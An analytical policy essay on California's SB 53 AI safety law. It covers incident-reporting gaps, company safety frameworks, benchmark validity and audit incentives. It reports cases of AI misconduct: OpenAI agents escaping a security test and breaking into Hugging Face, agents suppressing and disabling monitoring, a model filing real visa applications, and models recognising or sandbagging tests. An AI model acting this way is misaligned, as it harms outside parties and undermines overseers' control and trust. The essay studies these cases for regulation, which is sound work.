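One type is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury. The agents broke into a company that stores models, but no one has said that they took a frontier model's weights, and no one was hurt. Thieves could copy OpenAI's most capable model, and OpenAI would have no duty under this provision to tell the state until the theft injured or killed someone. The act's whistleblower chapter has a broader version that also covers property damage. It helps determine which employees the law protects from retaliation, but doesn't widen what the company must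 report.

Another type is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The break-in matches two kinds of event in the definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. However, its harm fell far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A lawyer might argue that even a small harm from this kind of risk counts, but "materialisation" most naturally means that the catastrophe happened.

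The statute also covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but no one was killed or injured, so this provision didn't apply. It still wouldn't have applied if the agents had wiped Hugging Face's servers and destroyed $100 million worth of other people's work, because it doesn't cover property damage.

The remaining type requires no injury. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. There is an exception for evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour, but OpenAI could not easily have relied on it, because the company was testing the models' security skills and had not asked them to deceive their testers. However, breaking out of an environment is not necessarily deception, so the rule would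 apply only if the agents misled OpenAI. Lawyers for OpenAI and Hugging Face would probably also disagree about whether an attack on one company demonstrates a materially higher risk of mass death.

So three types clearly fail, and the fourth is arguable. Some practising lawyers support the state's narrower reading. Months before the attack, the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) told companies that a critical safety incident meant "a high-consequence event". No court has ruled on which reading is correct. The state's reading may also influence other governments. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to matter across the United States and abroad.

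OpenAI's later disclosures fit the deception type better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This happened outside any test of deception. It would be reportable if the agents had used deceptive techniques and the incident demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and may have an interest in the answer.

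The gap probably made little difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, likely sooner than a 15-day deadline would have required, and Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion. The gap matters more for incidents that nobody publicised. Matias and Zhang write that other developers soon found similar incidents that no one had previously discovered or disclosed. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these were the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had noticed this at the time, and a broader definition had required it to report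 within a few days, officials could have asked before the larger attack how it was containing its tests. But the state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, and a duty to report wouldn't have helped with the incidents it missed.

The complaint is part of a lawsuit that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November. He sued under California's unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, both far older than SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth above safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, and said it had made extensive efforts to understand and address the problem. The court has not yet tested any of the allegations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation,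 much less than SB 53's maximum. He also wants a court order that would make OpenAI change how it works, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for financial penalties. To its credit, SB 53 expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so it did not obstruct his case.

Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake and that Newsom should have accepted the original. On 4 September he joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in calling the hack a "warning shot". The three urged AI companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing their work, with independent verification, because they expected the technology to move faster than governments. They added that the framework would not be a substitute for legislation.

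Two weeks later, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). By November, an expert panel had given him recommendations. They included wider incident reporting, a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wanted independent testing at every stage of "model training, development, and deployment", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). That would move the law's duties to the stages where the July attack could have been stopped. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

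SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack either. Its ban on unreasonably risky models exempted use for training and reasonable evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. The bill would have required developers to build a shutdown capability and write a protocol in advance, which might have shortened the attack if staff had noticed it early. It would more clearly have changed the reporting. The agents hacked another company without any user requesting it, and few people would deny that this is evidence about the risk of worse incidents.

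### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds are easy to understand. In July 2025 the draft set them at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and legislators later lowered the casualty threshold to 50 deaths or serious injuries. Federal bills have used similar numbers. Fixed numbers give developers a definite target for their assessments and keep the law from covering ordinary products. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice can do serious harm, and at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over such harms, but a law that tried to cover every such case would leave companies and officials less time to address pathogens and loss of control.

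A low threshold can also produce trivial reports. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was meant to fill in a practice form, but when that form did not load, it found the real one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) reports that officials processed none of the applications. An emergency services office that received hundreds of such reports might overlook a serious one.

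Yet in both the visa forms incident and the Hugging Face attack, a model under test reached a live system that its developer had not meant it to touch. An official who read both reports would learn something about how well companies contain their tests, though neither event came near 50 casualties.

The law's mistake is to use the same threshold for two purposes. The threshold sets how bad a future event must be before a developer has to plan for it. A high number makes sense for planning, because a company can assess the chance of a disaster before one happens. But the threshold also helps determine which past events a developer must report under the category based on catastrophic risk. A high number here excludes near misses, which are almost the only evidence available in the many years without a catastrophe.

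Requiring a single incident narrows the definition further. Suppose one model breaks into 100 companies over six months and does $20 million of damage to each. The damage totals $2 billion, twice the threshold, but a developer could argue that these were 100 separate incidents, each far below it.

SB 53 could keep its numerical threshold for risk assessment and use a different test for reports. A developer might have to report any escape from a test environment, any theft of a frontier model's weights, and any unauthorised access to an outside system, whether or not anyone was hurt. Minor events such as the visa forms would qualify, so the state would need a brief format for reporting them and some staff to read the reports. This would cost money, but little compared with training a frontier model.

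In October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, Hoefer reports, and it assigned an official to design the disclosure process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

### Whether this is hindsight

Any law looks bad when judged by the one event it missed. If the first serious incident of 2026 had involved a customer using a released model to plan a poisoning, people might now be praising SB 53's transparency reports and asking why anyone had worried about test environments. Wiener's own view of the law changed with events. In February, about a month after it took effect, he said it would make a good national standard, though he thought it was too soon to judge its effectiveness. After July he regretted the narrower version.

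It is fairer to judge the law by what a careful reader could have seen in September 2025, when Newsom signed it. Much of the evidence for the gap was in the text. The findings list loss of control as a source of catastrophic risk, and the framework provisions refer to models that circumvent oversight during internal use. The incident form must also record whether an event involved internal use. The drafters had therefore considered loss of control during internal use, but they still made most reports depend on an injury. A reader could have found the gap by asking whether a developer must report an escape that hurts nobody. The legislature also knew of an alternative, because SB 1047's broader wording was already a year old.

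Critics raised related but different objections before the attack. In November 2025 ARI argued that a federal version of SB 53 should require developers to avoid releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risk, and should let agencies set standards. ARI also argued that SB 53 would be hard to keep up to date as a federal standard. The act relies on an agency to recommend new definitions each year and on the legislature to adopt them, and ARI noted that California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year. Congress passes far fewer. Even in California, the annual review by the Department of Technology is required to cover only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It leaves out "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk", so it covers which companies the law binds but not which events they must report.

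Hindsight is a fair objection to claims that a stronger law would have prevented the July attack. Nobody in 2025 could have known that the first large escape would happen during a security test, and a stronger law might have failed for some other reason. But the attack shows that a frontier model can evade its developer's control, the type of event the legislature had named, without triggering the law's alarm.

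### What the sponsors claimed

A gap in a law counts as safety-washing only if someone has promised protection that the law does not provide. SB 53's supporters were generally careful about what they promised. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, called the bill a "transparency requirement" and adopted the working group's motto of "trust, but verify". The July analysis for the Assembly warned that the bill set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risk. The act's own findings state that the legislature intended to increase transparency and that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

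The claims about incident reporting went further. According to another finding, timely reports will let the government respond effectively if models develop advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. Agents that escape a test and hack a company on their own clearly have such a capability, but the state did not think OpenAI had to report them. In September 2025 an analysis for the California State Assembly likewise described the mechanism as ensuring that "severe or high-risk events are tracked and addressed in a timely manner". A legislator who relied on that description would have expected to hear about an event like the one at Hugging Face, and would have assumed that someone had the power to address it. But the Office of Emergency Services can only receive reports, review them and pass them on.

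The charge of safety-washing therefore fails against SB 53 as a whole but has some force against its incident reporting rules. Even there, the sponsors' conduct after July counts in their favour. Wiener conceded the problem within weeks, and the governor's panel proposed changes to both the scope and the deadline, so few people in Sacramento can still believe that the 2025 text covers an escape like this one. Newsom still calls the state's framework "nation-leading", which may be true, given how little other states and Congress have done. That label would become misleading if the legislature failed to adopt the panel's proposals and he continued to present the 2025 law as California's answer to models that escape.

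## Rules satisfied by writing documents

Wider definitions would bring more events under SB 53, but each developer would still write the safety standard it must meet. A company can fully comply with such a law without reducing the risk from its models.

Suppose a developer is testing whether its model can help with biological weapons. It could promise in its framework that if a model raises novices' success at a set laboratory task by more than a tenth, it will not release the model until an outside team has tried and failed to get round the safeguards. Or it could write that it "may consider additional mitigations, as appropriate" if it finds the risk "severe". Both sentences describe how the company responds to danger. An official could check the first against test results and launch dates, but the company could hardly break the second, because it decides what counts as severe and commits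 only to considering action.

SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep their safety frameworks vague. The law fines a developer for breaking its own framework, so every precise promise is something the Attorney General could sue over. A developer can also replace a promise that has become inconvenient without any official's approval, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

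Developers are under some pressure to write frameworks with substance. SB 53 prescribes the topics a framework must cover, ten of them according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, and a developer's employees, customers and critics can compare its framework with its rivals'. But they learn from it mainly what the company intends to do. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance, found only partial or vague alignment, and concluded that it "merely provides disclosure of intent". The choice of principles is open to dispute, but that description is fair.

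### How officials come to accept documents as proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the theory of symbolic compliance by studying how American employers responded to civil rights law. Her book *Working Law* (2016) describes a multi-step process that does not require anyone to lie.

In 1964 Congress banned employment discrimination but did not say what employers had to do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with advice. They often exaggerated the risk of lawsuits, and they recommended measures that were easy to set up and show to others, such as a written policy, an equal opportunity office or an internal grievance procedure. Employers copied one another until these measures became the normal sign of a law-abiding company.

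The people who ran the structures then gradually reinterpreted the law in managers' terms. They might treat a complaint of racial discrimination as a personality clash, which a manager could settle with a transfer or training. Employees who saw the policy and the complaints office tended to assume their employer treated people fairly, so some never sued.

Finally, the judges who heard the cases that did reach court had seen the same structures at every respectable employer. They first mentioned the structures, then treated them as relevant evidence, and eventually inferred from their existence that an employer had not discriminated, without asking whether the structures worked. By then the courts were taking the meaning of the law from the organisations it was supposed to govern. In 1998, for example, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence in some harassment cases if they had taken reasonable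 care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures.

Lauren Edelman and four colleagues tested the last step in *When Organizations Rule* (2011). They coded 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to employers' structures more often over time, especially when the plaintiffs had little power. The study can't show how many of those employers had actually discriminated. Some grievance procedures do help people, so a judge can reasonably give weight to a good one, but not the same weight to a bad one.

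Frontier AI has followed the early steps of this account quite closely. Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and more promised to do so around the 2024 international summit in Seoul. Legislators then built SB 53 and parts of the European rules around the same kind of document. They had good reason to, since there was almost no other practice to copy. But as a result, the regulated companies now show compliance through a kind of document they designed themselves.

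In the last step, judges or regulators treat a framework as proof of care. This has not yet happened in a reported case, but Illinois's SB 3444, the liability-shield bill, would have had the same effect without a court ruling.

### Grading the frameworks

How much a law like SB 53 can enforce depends on what companies have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had promised to publish frameworks but had not.

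The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept for each danger, even if only in words. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% for addressing it with sparse detail, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A statement that the company "will" do something scored higher than one that it "may consider" doing it. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

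| Part of the framework | Median company | Highest-scoring company | A company that copied the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Cohere came last overall with 8%. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger not yet listed, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds typically used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do on loss of control, rather than safeguards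 against it.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies kept their discretion over the most costly decisions, such as pausing development, and that outsiders could not tell who in the company made the final decision. Several companies measured their models' risk relative to what competitors had already released. If every company does this, each can lower its standards because the others have.

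The grades call for some caution. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, had led the work it was based on. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company that came third with 24%. Other graders rank companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a company's wider conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas this study put Meta slightly ahead because Meta had made more explicit written commitments. Under the study's method, a company also gets credit for having a process, even a poor one.

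A company's score therefore does not prove whether it is careful or keeps its word. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on the model. Still, a law that holds companies to their own frameworks depends on what those frameworks say. If a careful company with a vague framework becomes less careful, the state has almost nothing to enforce.

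### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 of which earned the top score in the study, originally included a pledge to pause if a model became capable enough to need certain safeguards, until Anthropic had them ready. In February 2026, the company published a third version without that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

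Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful company might make the world less safe, because less careful developers would then set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also said experience had exposed problems with the original design: tests were often too weak to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and a single company probably could not achieve the strongest safeguards. In place of the pledge, the company promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risk from its models. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

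This argument is serious. If Anthropic had paused and its customers had simply moved to a company with half its score, the total risk might well have gone up. The new policy also gives readers a more accurate picture of what Anthropic will do than a pledge the company no longer meant to keep. Regular risk reports could be worth more than a promise about a hypothetical future.

Still, a pledge to pause matters most when competitors are close, because that is when a company most wants to continue. Anthropic no longer pledges to pause in that situation. Anyone who had relied on the pledge, such as a legislator who thought voluntary policies made a law less urgent, had no say in the change. The company's reasoning supports a rule that binds all developers better than it supports letting each set its own.

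The case also shows that a disclosure law may cover little of a company's safety policy. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet its duties under SB 53, but Stelling and colleagues graded the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. A developer can put its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and keep its legal filing modest. California could then probably enforce only the filing, while public debate would mostly be about the policy.

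xAI's revision is harder to defend than Anthropic's. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published that August, no longer contained them. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. A regulator with power over the text could have asked.

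### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect with little administrative support in place. In early 2026 the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official system for incident reports, so developers had to use interim contact details on its website, Mondaq reported. Ziosi and twelve co-authors published the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing the law that November, more than ten months after it took effect. They still treated several basic matters as choices for California to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

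The Carnegie report is broadly favourable. It accepts the case for gathering evidence before fixing the rules, and calls SB 53 "a critical first step". It describes an approach in which companies design their own safeguards and government bodies check companies' claims. But it also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Those two changes would let the state verify companies' claims instead of trusting them. One author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the project now works at OpenAI. These moves show how few people have the expertise to check companies' claims and how readily the companies hire them, though they do not discredit the report.

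Outsiders cannot yet tell how well developers have complied. Developers send their summaries of internal risk to the state in confidence, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised report on incidents until 2027. ARI predicted in 2025 that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

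Even after Attorney General Rob Bonta became suspicious, the state still seems to have lacked a lot of information. He served OpenAI with a subpoena in September 2026 over its agents' attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office says it cannot establish the scope of the problem because the company has not answered detailed questions. In his complaint, quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He also calls the company's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI disputes this account, and its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively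 with Bonta's office.

Whatever the court decides, a frontier transparency law had been in effect for almost nine months when Bonta had to seek facts about how OpenAI tested its models. If the state had been verifying companies' claims all along, it would have started with more of those facts.

### The European code

The European Union also relies on documents that companies write, but gives a regulator more power over them. The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires a developer of the most capable models to write a framework that covers cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer also has to define levels of risk, explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and give the EU's AI Office a report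 on each model when it puts the model on the market.

A company may decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but it must still comply with the AI Act, the binding law behind the code, and show by other means that it does. Signing makes compliance easier to show.

The Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53.

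These powers make a vague framework less useful to the company that wrote it. If a developer writes that it "may consider" safeguards, the AI Office can ask which ones, on what evidence, and for which model. A company that cannot answer has a problem even if it has kept every promise it made. But the developer still makes the first judgement of what risk is acceptable, and the AI Office needs staff who can recognise when a fluent answer is inadequate.

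Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so for a year developers could ignore them without risking a fine. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. At the end of November 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for less than four months. Europe's rules are stronger in design than California's, but Europe does not yet have an enforcement record to judge.

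### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 addresses a different harm, but it is older and has a longer record. It covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer who uses such a tool must commission an independent audit for racial and sex bias, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* called it one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

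For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

The researchers could not say how many of the others were breaking the law. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law. In nearly all the published audits, the software selected each group at more than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group, a common rule of thumb for detecting discrimination. The software may have been fair, or employers who saw bad results may have decided that the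 law didn't apply to them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had the authority to investigate, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of its work. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations in the same group. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit. An agency that mostly checks documents is likely to miss such employers.

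DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors judged enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records, little proactive enforcement and inadequate review of the bias audits. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them. If it does, the law may work better in its fourth year.

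Much of this does not carry over to frontier AI. Thousands of employers in New York might use hiring software, and outsiders can't see which ones do. Frontier models are trained by only a handful of well-known companies, and a threshold based on computing power makes it harder for a developer to claim that the law doesn't apply to it. If one failed to publish a framework, journalists and rivals would notice within days. These companies also have large legal departments and far more to lose from a scandal than a mid-sized employer that doesn't post an audit.

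The remaining weaknesses arise after publication. A developer still decides whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, much as an employer decides whether its software counts as a hiring tool. An agency can still confirm that a document exists without checking whether it is any good. Almost nobody outside a developer can see how it runs its internal tests, whereas an outsider can test a hiring tool by sending it made-up applications.

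### When a duty to plan works

This does not mean that governments should write detailed safety rules instead. The case for SB 53 was that officials did not yet know which safeguards worked. AEI likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because prescriptive rules cannot keep up with the technology.

*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, distinguishes three kinds of rule. A government can tell companies which equipment or methods to use, or it can set a result and let them choose how to reach it. The third kind requires companies to study their own operations, write a plan for controlling the hazards, and carry it out. American seafood processors work under a rule of this kind. Each must identify the points at which its product could become contaminated, set limits such as a maximum temperature at those points, and keep records that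 inspectors can check. Canned tuna and raw oysters need different plans, and each processor knows its own plant better than the inspectors do.

Coglianese and Lazer found that this approach suits industries in which companies differ too much for one rule to fit many of them, and in which the government can't easily measure the harm it wants to prevent. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, since no regulator can measure a catastrophe that has not happened. It meets the first less well, because a few developers build rather similar systems, which makes a common rule more feasible than it was for seafood. But those systems change so much from year to year that a rule written for one generation may not fit the next.

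Some evidence suggests that planning duties can work. In the 1990s, more than a dozen American states required factories to write plans for reducing toxic chemicals, in several cases without requiring them to carry the plans out. The economist Lori Bennear compared factories in states with and without these laws, and reported in 2007 that factories that had to plan had cut their toxic releases by more. The effect seems to have faded after about six years, perhaps because managers had by then made the cheap improvements. Bennear could measure the effect only because federal law already required factories to report how many pounds of each chemical they released. No comparable figure exists for the risk from AI models, so a legislature could not easily tell whether developers' plans were reducing that risk.

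*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to frontier AI. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper therefore recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. This recommendation rests on seven assumptions: regulators understand the risks poorly; safety practices are immature; developers are in the best position to improve those practices; developers' incentives differ from the public interest; regulators lack expertise and access to information; regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules in advance; and developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law demands.

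Most of these assumptions look reasonable. Because two of them concern bad incentives and ill-informed officials, Schuett and colleagues want flexibility to be combined with close oversight, by regulators and third parties, of how developers apply the principles. They also want governments to build up their own expertise urgently. SB 53 allows the flexibility but omits most of the oversight. It also requires less than a broad principle would. A regulator enforcing a duty to be "safe and secure" could tell a developer that its safeguards were inadequate, but SB 53 gives no California official that power.

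A duty to plan is likely to reduce risk if an outsider can check whether the company's staff follow the plan and can make the company strengthen a plan that is too weak. The company also has to tell the outsider before it weakens a commitment, early enough for an objection to affect the decision. Without these conditions, the duty still helps a conscientious developer organise its work and gives critics something to quote, but it does little about a developer that treats the plan as legal paperwork.

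California may be moving in this direction. In November 2026 Newsom's panel recommended that "the state, not companies themselves" should set baseline standards for AI developers, according to the Governor of California. CalMatters reports that the panel also wants developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency, which is much harder to fake than a written description of shutdown procedures. In the governor's announcement, Newsom accused President Trump of leaving regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse", a complaint that also applies to SB 53, which Newsom signed.

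A state that doubts its ability to write a baseline could start with what companies have already promised. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every SaferAI criterion would score three times the median, and the state could require every large developer to come close to that. But companies might stop volunteering stronger commitments if they knew each one could become compulsory, so officials would also have to raise the baseline on their own judgement.

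## Tests and audits that reassure without protecting

A baseline set by the state is useful only if someone can tell whether a model meets it. To check this, legislators usually rely on tests and outside audits, which voters understand and tend to trust. That trust is justified if the test measures the danger, the tester would report a bad result, and a bad result obliges somebody to act.

A required safety test can give a state a report signed by an outside expert without making the public any safer. Suppose the state requires a yearly test of whether a model helps novices produce a pathogen. If the questions come from a textbook, the model may do badly on them and still be good at explaining why an experiment failed. If the developer hired the tester and can hire someone else next year, the tester has a reason to pick questions that are unlikely to reveal a problem. If the law attaches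 no consequences to a bad result, the developer can file the report and release the model on schedule.

### Whether the test measures the danger

Some safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. Richard Ren and colleagues demonstrated this in *Safetywashing* (2024), the paper that applied the word to benchmarks. They collected the results of dozens of language models on standard tests of ability, in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. They then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum of test results on which the models differ most, to give each model a single score:

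*capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ*

Each *z* is the model's result on one test, in standard deviations above or below the average model, and each *w* is that test's weight. The single score accounted for about three quarters of the variation in results, because a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

Next, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation near 1 means more capable models almost always look safer. A correlation near 0 means the benchmark measures something other than capability, and a negative correlation means more capable models look more dangerous.

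About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. It was about −0.5 for MACHIAVELLI, which records harmful behaviour in text-based games, and close to −0.9 for WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

These figures describe models that developers replaced long ago, but the method still shows how a law could go wrong. If a law required steady improvement on a benchmark with a correlation of 0.8, a developer could comply by training a larger model it had already planned. That model would probably also know more about weapons, so it could be more dangerous despite its higher safety score.

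A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, whatever the cause. The correlation matters when someone credits the improvement to safety work or a safety law, because the improvement would probably have happened without either.

Researchers can also build tests that avoid the problem. In 2025 Ren and colleagues released MASK, a test designed to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It records a model's answer to a neutral question, then puts the model under pressure to say something else and checks whether the answers conflict. Ren and colleagues found that larger models knew more but were not more honest.

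Small changes in how a request is written can also alter a model's score. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 160 dangerous requests from AIRBench, a benchmark built from government regulations and company policies. A model passes if it refuses. The researchers wrote each request in 20 ways that differed only in details such as punctuation, capital letters and the introductory sentence, and had another model judge the 35,200 answers. Most models' safety scores varied by at least 5% depending on the format, and Mixtral 8x7B's varied by as much as 20%.

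Stanovsky and colleagues compare safety benchmarks with crash tests. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h should also protect them at 60, because engineers know which physical quantities determine the damage. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so good results on a benchmark's questions guarantee little about other questions. They conclude that approval based on benchmarks "will falsely certify unsafe systems". They would rather have regulators require human oversight of high-risk uses and audit what systems do after release.

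The experiment is narrower than that conclusion. The models had at most 70 billion parameters and were far from the frontier even in 2025, and refusing a request is only one kind of safety. A regulator could also test many wordings and report the worst result, which is what matters against an attacker who can keep rephrasing. The proposed remedy suits hospitals and courts better than catastrophic risk. Human oversight of a medical diagnosis would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving their test environment, and an audit of real-world outcomes would come too late to stop a pathogen. To prevent catastrophes, regulators need some evidence before a model is released, even if it is imperfect.

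That evidence has become harder to interpret because models can recognise tests. Since 2025 several research groups, including some at the developers, have found that leading models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and sometimes mention it in their written reasoning. Tests will overstate a model's safety if it behaves better when tested, and understate its dangerous abilities if it deliberately does badly. Evaluators can make tests more realistic and search a model's internal workings for signs that it has recognised one, but they have to keep up as models get better at recognising tests. A test would be especially easy to recognise if a legislature had written its questions into law.

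A bad result on a safety test is usually stronger evidence than a good one. If a model walks a novice through a dangerous procedure, it has that ability. If it fails to, it may lack the ability, but the evaluators may also have asked in the wrong way or had too little time, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. A law can reasonably stop a release because of a bad result, but legislators who treat a good result as proof of safety claim more than the test can show.

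### Who chooses and pays the tester

The best evidence on how paying an auditor affects the audit comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to undergo a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who reported to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year randomised trial at 473 plants, on which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator.

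About half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, which is called back-checking. In the second year, auditors whose readings proved accurate earned more.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while repeated measurements put the true share at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully about plants that had not hired them. Most of them evidently knew how to measure pollution but underreported it when the plant was paying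 them.

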